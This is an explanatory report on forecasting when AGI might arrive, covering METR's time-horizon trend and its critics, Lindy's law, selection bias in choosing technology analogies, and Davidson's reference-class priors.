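Alexander makes the solar-style argument with three cases in which forecasters expected a trend to bend just as they were analysing it. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, the IEA kept drawing flat lines for solar power (he uses Hoekstra's chart), and in February 2026 a team of researchers drew a similar line for AI. He accepts that no exponential trend lasts forever, but argues that one can last much longer than people expect. He slightly overstates the solar case by claiming that deployment grows at the same rate every year, when the rate has varied a lot and installations will probably fall in 2026.

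The AI trend comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The AI then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results:

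log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a human takes, p is the AI's chance of success, α reflects the AI's ability, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
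| o3 | April 2025 | Nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

METR enlarged its set of tasks in early 2026, so the older and newer figures aren't exactly comparable. According to a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. The table shows about the same rate. From GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew 1,500-fold, which is between ten and eleven doublings in six years.

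Growth then sped up from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post. METR predicted in 2025 that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. The 50% horizon would reach a month in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven months, or in spring 2027 if it grew tenfold a year.

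METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day of anyone's job. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the human times are those of a capable newcomer, not someone who already knows the project. AI does worse on messier work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the length of the horizons varied widely between them.

### The S-curve paper

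An S-curve, or sigmoid, looks exponential at first, then slows after an inflection point and flattens towards a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to METR's results for 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the date on their paper. The best models around that time had time horizons of about two hours. Because the inflection point of such a curve is at half its ceiling, the fit implies that time horizons would level off at roughly four hours.

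Ge and colleagues got such a different answer from METR partly because they measured error differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizon itself. On that scale, missing GPT-2 by a factor of ten is an error of only 18 seconds, and the last few models largely determine the curve's shape. The S-curve matched the data more closely by this measure, but it had an extra parameter, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. METR also objects that when all the data come from the early part of an S-curve, tiny differences can produce very different ceilings.

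The data were also out of date. The newest model in the paper is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. By 9 February 2026, the paper's date, METR had already published results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both above the implied ceiling.

On 20 February METR added Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to its time-horizon data. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models on the day the paper it discusses appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". GPT-5.3-Codex alone would have been weak evidence against the paper, since its horizon of about 5.8 hours was no better than GPT-5.2's. But Opus 4.6's horizon was double the previous record and about three times the implied ceiling.

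These results refute the simple S-curve, but Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is more interesting and did not fail. It treats an AI's ability as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the underlying language model. "Reasoning" is the later training that teaches it to work through problems step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The two γs are constants, and each technology follows an S-curve. In the fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing quickly until the last inflection point and then levels off. The combined curve stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so the February results were not evidence against the combined curve.

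On this account, the trend has been exponential because a second breakthrough arrived as the first was fading, and it will continue only if more breakthroughs follow. Ge and colleagues also consider continued exponential growth plausible. They wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, and did not claim to have a rigorous forecast of their own.

METR's chart ends just before the two forecasts diverge, so it can't show whether the second model was right. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The mathematical proofs of September and November 2026 hardly suggest a plateau, but nobody has converted them into hours of software work.

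### What the time horizon measures

METR's results had become less certain even before then. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that as models solve more of the tasks, the estimates depend more on choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. On a trend that doubles every seven months, a 20% reduction equals a little over two months of progress.

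*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) made a more fundamental criticism, based on a reanalysis of METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The two statisticians instead estimated this relationship from the data, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

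Across the whole set of tasks, how long a task takes humans is still a good guide to how hard it is for AI. But repeated attempts at one task add less information than they seem to. When an AI attempted the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under the standard method, which treats attempts as independent.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each system's ability directly and rescaled it, they got almost the same curve as METR. But they see no reason to assume that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is will hold for tasks longer than the current ones, which take up to 30 hours. A month-long task might be slightly harder than a week-long one, or vastly harder. Solar forecasters never had this problem, because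 a gigawatt measured the same amount of power in 2005 and 2025.

### Alexander's default rule

Alexander thinks the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand its causes. For people who don't trust anyone's account of the causes, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose a trend will last T years in total and someone looks at it after t years. If that moment falls at random within the trend's life, t/T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least another s years if T is at least t + s, which is the same as t/T being no more than t/(t + s). So

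chance of lasting another s years = t / (t + s)

Alexander takes AI's trend to have lasted seven years. Its chance of lasting two more years is 7/9, or 78%, and its chance of lasting another seven is 7/14, or 50%. Alexander calls seven more years the "average", but it is the median. The average under this formula is infinite because a small share of trends last extremely long.

The result depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander mentions two dates, 2019 and the release of GPT-1, which he places in 2017 (it was 2018). The table adds three others, all measured to May 2026, when he was writing.

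| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it lasts 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012: neural networks begin their run of striking results | 14 | 13% | 58% |
| 2017: Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 | 18% | 47% |
| 2019: start of the "scaling era" | 7 | 22% | 41% |
| Start of 2024: growth in time horizons speeds up | 2.3 | 46% | 19% |
| September 2024: first reasoning model | 1.7 | 55% | 14% |

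Alexander's reasoning seems to favour one of the later dates. He proposes counting from the last time the trend changed shape, which would be around 2024 if growth rose from threefold to tenfold a year then. Someone who cares only whether AI keeps improving, at whatever speed, can reasonably count from 2012. Choosing the start date is a small case of reference class tennis, and the rule doesn't determine which date is right.

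The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to write essays about trends when they are dramatic and being debated, which may well be late in the trend. The rule also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing else, but Alexander himself reports that forecasters who study data centres and spending expect the current pace to be sustainable for another few years. It isn't clear what would count as the end of the trend, either. If horizons went back to tripling every year, someone who had bet on tenfold growth would say the trend had ended, but AI would still be improving very quickly.

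The rule can even support the fusion-style argument. People have been trying to build fusion power stations since the 1950s, and thinking machines for about as long. After 70 years without success, the rule gives either project a 10/80, or one in eight, chance of succeeding in the next ten years. For AI that is surely too pessimistic, because it ignores everything models have learned to do since 2019. But anyone who rejects the calculation because of that progress is no longer treating AI as a complete mystery, and should also consider what has been driving the progress and how long it can continue.

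### Where the curve leads

Sceptics can accept the whole time-horizon trend and still doubt that it leads to AGI. The solar curve measured installed capacity, which was what people were trying to predict. The time-horizon curve measures the length of the well-specified software tasks that AI can complete half the time. Even a forecaster who extends it correctly needs a separate argument that AI will match people at most cognitive tasks. If continual learning is an unsolved problem, for example, an AI might complete a month-long project and remember nothing useful from it for the next one.

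Williams identifies three claims that people tend to make together: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. METR's curve is good evidence about the direction of the first claim, since building AI involves a lot of software work. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly the world would change, which depends on factories, laws and other things that METR doesn't test.

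Sceptics also reply that whatever drives the curve can run out. According to Ge and colleagues, this has already happened once, when base models became too expensive to keep scaling up at the same pace. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the tenfold pace of scaling reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, will also slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company can multiply a small part of its budget by ten in a year, but it can't keep doing that with the whole budget. The post still gives a median of three years to AGI, so it is possible to expect a slowdown without expecting AGI to be far off.

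Optimists reply that when one source of progress fades, another usually replaces it. Alexander gives the example of the air speed record, which rose with propellers and then with several kinds of jet engine. But the record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody wanted to pay for the next technology. A new source of progress may also come late. AI research had long slumps in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, although they hardly show on a graph of computer chess ratings.

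Alexander argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level should either explain what will stop it or accept something like his default rule. That is fair, and Ge and colleagues' second model is a serious attempt at such an explanation. People who use the curve to forecast AGI also need to explain what time horizon would amount to AGI and why, and METR's own caveats make that hard to do for any number of hours.

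## Whether citing fusion and quantum computing is selective

Before anyone can argue from fusion or solar power to AI, somebody has to pick that technology out of all the others. Optimists can object that doubters pick unfairly. Their charge runs as follows:

1. People think of fusion power and quantum computing as technologies of the future because nobody has finished them.
2. Once a technology arrives, people stop thinking of it as a technology of the future.
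3. So a reference class drawn from the technologies of the future will show lateness, however many other technologies came early.
4. So the lateness of fusion and quantum computing says nothing about how often technologies are late, and gives no reason to expect AGI to be late.

Suppose experts in 1970 forecast 100 technologies for 2000, and 90 arrived early while ten are still unfinished. A list of the technologies people are still waiting for would contain only those ten, all of them late. If only 20 had arrived early and 80 were unfinished, the list would be longer, but everything on it would still be late. Electric rocket propulsion was once the subject of the same joke as fusion, but it left the list when it succeeded.

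The charge of selectivity needs two corrections. First, an unfinished technology isn't necessarily late, because its forecast date may not have passed. For example, Michele Mosca gave a code-breaking quantum computer an even chance of arriving by 2031. The list includes late technologies and ones that aren't due yet, but no early ones, and that omission is enough to support the optimists' charge. Second, its conclusion goes too far, because it doesn't answer the LessWrong post's argument, which compares obstacles instead of missed dates.

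### Selection on the outcome

Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which is the outcome a study is trying to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from economic development. Many scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico because their economies grew unusually fast. In all five, the government tightly controlled workers and trade unions, and the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

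Researchers who linked labour repression to fast growth hadn't checked whether slow-growing countries repressed labour less. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent strikes) to 4 (unions banned or under complete state control) and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and countries with more repression tended to grow slightly more slowly.

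People can make this mistake without looking at the outcome. Among East Asian countries alone, repression did go with higher growth, and explained 56% of the variation in it. A specialist who chose those countries for their location would still have a biased sample, because East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1% in Africa. Someone who chooses fusion as an example of "hard physics" may be making much the same mistake.

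Collier and Mahoney (1996) argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* that a choice of cases causes bias if it is correlated with the outcome even after the researcher has allowed for the explanatory factors under study. In their illustration, the outcome rises by 0.77 for each unit of the explanatory factor, but dropping every case with a low outcome cuts the apparent effect to 0.18. Dropping cases with a low value of the explanatory factor wouldn't distort the estimate this way if the relationship is linear. A doubter may therefore choose technologies for their features, but choosing them because they were late would bias the comparison.

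Collier and Mahoney add that whether a sample is biased depends on the question. Fusion alone shows that physicists can wait 70 years for a technology, but a doubter who claims that technologies like AGI usually arrive late needs a representative set of them.

Bias can also enter before anyone chooses a case. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, point out that even a data set covering every country leaves out the states that didn't survive. A list of future technologies has a similar gap, except that technologies are removed from it when they succeed. Someone who picked from the list at random, with no wish to make technology look slow, would still never pick one that had arrived early.

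### Choosing by features

Doubters can reply that they chose fusion and quantum computing because, like AGI, they involve unsolved science, a distant goal, and forecasts made by enthusiasts. By Collier and Mahoney's standard, choosing cases this way is legitimate only if one can recognise these features without knowing the outcome.

"Unsolved science" fails that test if it means unsolved today. A technology whose basic science is still unsolved in 2026 can't have arrived, so selecting on this feature also selects on the outcome. The fair approach is to judge each technology as it stood at the time of the forecast. The Human Genome Project, which finished early, then arguably belongs in the class, because its planners in 1988 were relying on machines that nobody had built. The class also gains some technologies that arrived later than predicted, such as Herbert Simon's computer chess champion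 and Sergey Brin's driverless cars for everyone.

Late cases outnumber early ones on this rough list, but the count is weak evidence because the cases, like fusion and quantum computing, were drawn from famous stories. There is better evidence that forecasters' enthusiasm affects their forecasts, since solar power and the COVID vaccines both fell short of their promoters' promises but beat outsiders' forecasts. That is a good reason to discount an AI company's date for AGI, but not a date from a panel with no commercial interest in it.

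Doubters also have a better defence than pointing to shared features. AGI is itself unfinished after about 70 years of trying, so it makes sense to compare it with other technologies that people had pursued for decades without success. The comparison is fair if it includes those that later arrived. Powered flight belongs in the group as of 1900, nearly 60 years after William Henson patented his steam aeroplane, and so does electric propulsion from the time when it was treated as a joke. The relevant figure is how many such technologies arrived in the following ten or twenty years, and fusion, with its missed dates, is only one case among them.

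### The same charge against the early arrivals

Choosing the Human Genome Project, solar power and the COVID vaccines as examples could equally be called selective, since people cite them because they came early. Each has a counterpart that came late or not at all: the Superconducting Super Collider for the genome project, the price targets of the 1970s for solar power, and the HIV vaccine for the COVID vaccines.

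Scott Alexander's examples of birth rates and solar power have the same weakness, because he chose trends that forecasters had wrongly expected to change. Trends that changed roughly when forecasters expected are much less memorable, but someone would have to count them too before concluding that forecasters usually predict a change too soon.

Selected cases can still refute a sweeping claim. The Human Genome Project refutes a doubter's claim that ambitious projects always slip, and fusion refutes an optimist's claim that technology always outruns cautious forecasts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long safety plan from Google DeepMind, cites Ernest Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and Simon's prediction that machines would soon do any human work, and concludes only that nobody should put much confidence in one particular future. Citing one mistake in each direction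 at least avoids suggesting that the errors all go one way.

### The reference class problem

Even if both sides agreed to take a fair sample, they would still have to decide what to sample. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that any individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, and the outcome being predicted may occur at quite different rates in each. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, later advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. A life insurer can follow this advice because it has records of many thousands of people of the same age, sex and medical history. For AGI, a class narrow enough to be clearly relevant has no past members.

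Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every major account of probability faces some version of the reference class problem, including accounts that treat probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies. A person with a 30% degree of belief in AGI by 2036 still has to decide which facts about AGI to base the 30% on.

In *Multitudinous outside views*, a superforecaster considers how to estimate how long Kim Jong-un will live. One could start from the life expectancy of North Korean men, which is 68, or from the ages at which his relatives died. His brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. The most relevant class might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only member. The superforecaster argues that people always use some model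 of how the world works to choose their reference classes. For example, a demographer will think of men Kim's age, while a political scientist will think of dictators.

The post also guesses which classes Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky would use for AI. Hanson's would be supposedly game-changing technologies that haven't yet attracted much investment, and Yudkowsky's would be the evolution of intelligence, greatly sped up. Investment in AI has since become enormous, so AI no longer fits the class the post assigns to Hanson, although the question about its future hasn't changed.

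### How Davidson combined several classes

No method removes the problem, but forecasters can reduce bias in their choices, for instance by choosing the features before looking at the outcomes. Geddes advises researchers to define the whole set of cases a claim applies to, and to draw from it at random if it is too large to study in full. For technology, the topics in Japan's expert surveys would be a good set to draw from, because the organisers wrote them before anyone knew what would happen. Ideally, people who didn't know the outcomes would sort the cases, though that is hard to arrange for anything as famous as fusion.

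Another way is to use several reference classes and say how much each one counts. The most thorough attempt at this for AGI is Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He considers what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and have since heard only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has built AGI.

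The simplest approach treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years of failure. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 such years, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 20%. But the same rule would have given AI's founders a 50% chance of success in their first year, which is absurd. Davidson replaces the 2 with a number N, where 1/N is a sensible chance for the first year:

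chance next year = 1 / (N + n)

Combining the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 gives

chance by 2036 = 16 / (N + 79)

Davidson used four reference classes to choose N.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
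| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The estimates for ambitious technologies draw on 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Davidson acknowledges that this again selects on the outcome, and the cautious figure of 1/300 is meant to correct for it. The class of high-impact technologies serves as a check. If scientists are working on ten such technologies and each has a good chance of success every year, the method would predict implausibly many transformative inventions per decade. The data are best for the conjectures, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

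Davidson found no useful formula for combining the four, and used judgement to choose a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300. The best guess gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, and the ends of the range give 1.5% and 9%.

If the chance of success in the first year is 1/300, then 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/364. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2036 because people have failed for so long is therefore relying mostly on a prior belief that it is extremely hard. Like Alexander's default rule, the formula gives nearly the same answer for fusion power as for AGI unless the forecaster starts with different first-year chances.

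Davidson then made the forecast depend on effort as well as time. Counting growth in the number of researchers instead of years raised the best guess to 8%, and counting growth in computing power raised it to 15%. For the final estimate, Davidson gave each of the three versions a starting weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI can't be built 10%, then adjusted the weights to account for the failure to build AGI so far.

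A simpler case from the report illustrates that adjustment. It starts with equal weight on first-year chances of 1/100 and 1/1,000. The probability of not building AGI by 2020 was about 61% under the first assumption and 94% under the second, so the weights move from 50:50 to 39:61. After this kind of adjustment, Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. Davidson calculated that the central estimate would fall to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025.

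### Objections to the method

Most of the criticism concerns the choice of classes. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), which is broadly favourable, says this choice is subjective and makes a very large difference to the result. Davidson's reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions (such as immortality and turning lead into gold), hard business problems, and the time between the first idea for a machine and a working one. Davidson didn't work out what first-year chances these classes would imply. He concedes that words like "ambitious" and "serious" are vague and that a reasonable person could differ by at least a factor of three in either direction. A factor of three alone moves the basic 4% estimate to between 1.6% and 9%.

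A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's article, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called the prior "useless" because no clear event counts as the first trial. The reply was that treating progress as a series of trials has little effect on the answer, which depends mostly on the first-year chance and the reference classes used to set it. That is a good defence of the mathematics, but it confirms that the answer depends on a judgement about which technologies AGI resembles. Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers whose readers have to search for them.

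A more serious limitation is that the method ignores what AI can do. In the version that counts years, the estimated chance of AGI in the following year keeps falling until AGI arrives, even if models prove famous conjectures in the meantime. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* contrasts Davidson's 8% with an inside-view forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing power a transformative AI would need. In 2020 Cotra gave a 15% chance of such an AI by 2036, with a median of 2052, and two years later moved the median to 2040. Davidson intended the 8% as a starting point that people would adjust for other evidence, and far more of that evidence exists in 2026 than in 2021.

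Nobody can yet check the 8% figure, but Davidson suggests testing the method by collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, applying the same reasoning to them, and seeing whether the probabilities would have been about right. Such a list would also avoid selecting technologies by how they turned out, provided it included the now-forgotten predictions.

### An example with invented numbers

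The dispute between fusion and solar power fits the same framework. Suppose that technologies in a fusion-like class have a 5% chance of arriving by their forecast date, and those in a solar-like class have a 70% chance. A forecaster who can't tell which class AGI belongs to might give them equal weight:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 70% = 37.5%

Now suppose the forecaster learns that customers are paying for early, imperfect versions of the technology, and that this happens with 80% of solar-like technologies but only 20% of fusion-like ones. The evidence is four times likelier in the solar-like class, so the weights move from 50:50 to 20:80:

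0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 70% = 57%

Other people would start from different weights.

| Starting weights (fusion-like : solar-like) | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 11.5% | 25% |
| 50:50 | 37.5% | 57% |
| 10:90 | 63.5% | 68% |

All three forecasters accept the same history and evidence. The doubter and the optimist begin 52 percentage points apart and end 43 points apart. To reach 57%, the doubter would need evidence 36 times more likely in the solar-like class than in the fusion-like class. Changing the historical rate matters much less. If the fusion-like rate were 10% instead of 5%, the forecaster with equal weights would start at 40% instead of 37.5%. Further research into fusion's record would do little to settle the argument, because the two sides disagree mainly about how far AGI resembles fusion. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues report that real forecasters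 with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines.

The strength of the evidence is also open to dispute. If paying customers were only twice as likely in the solar-like class, the middle forecaster would end at 48%. Someone who put AGI in the solar-like class because it already has customers would also be counting the same evidence twice if they then used those customers to raise the weight of that class. Rising revenue and growing investment aren't independent signs either, since each encourages the other.

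Adding more classes helps a little. If a third class had a 25% chance, close to the measured rate for expert panels, equal weights on all three would give 33%. In the comments on *Multitudinous outside views*, one reader noted that the number of possible classes has no natural limit, which makes it hard to assign weights sensibly. The author replied that weights are better than nothing, but that it is better to understand what causes the outcome and choose classes to match.

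The two rates in the example also describe different kinds of forecast, since one represents enthusiasts' dates and the other an energy agency's projections. If the AGI date comes from a company that is building AGI, the right solar figure is the much poorer record of the people who promoted solar panels in the 1970s.
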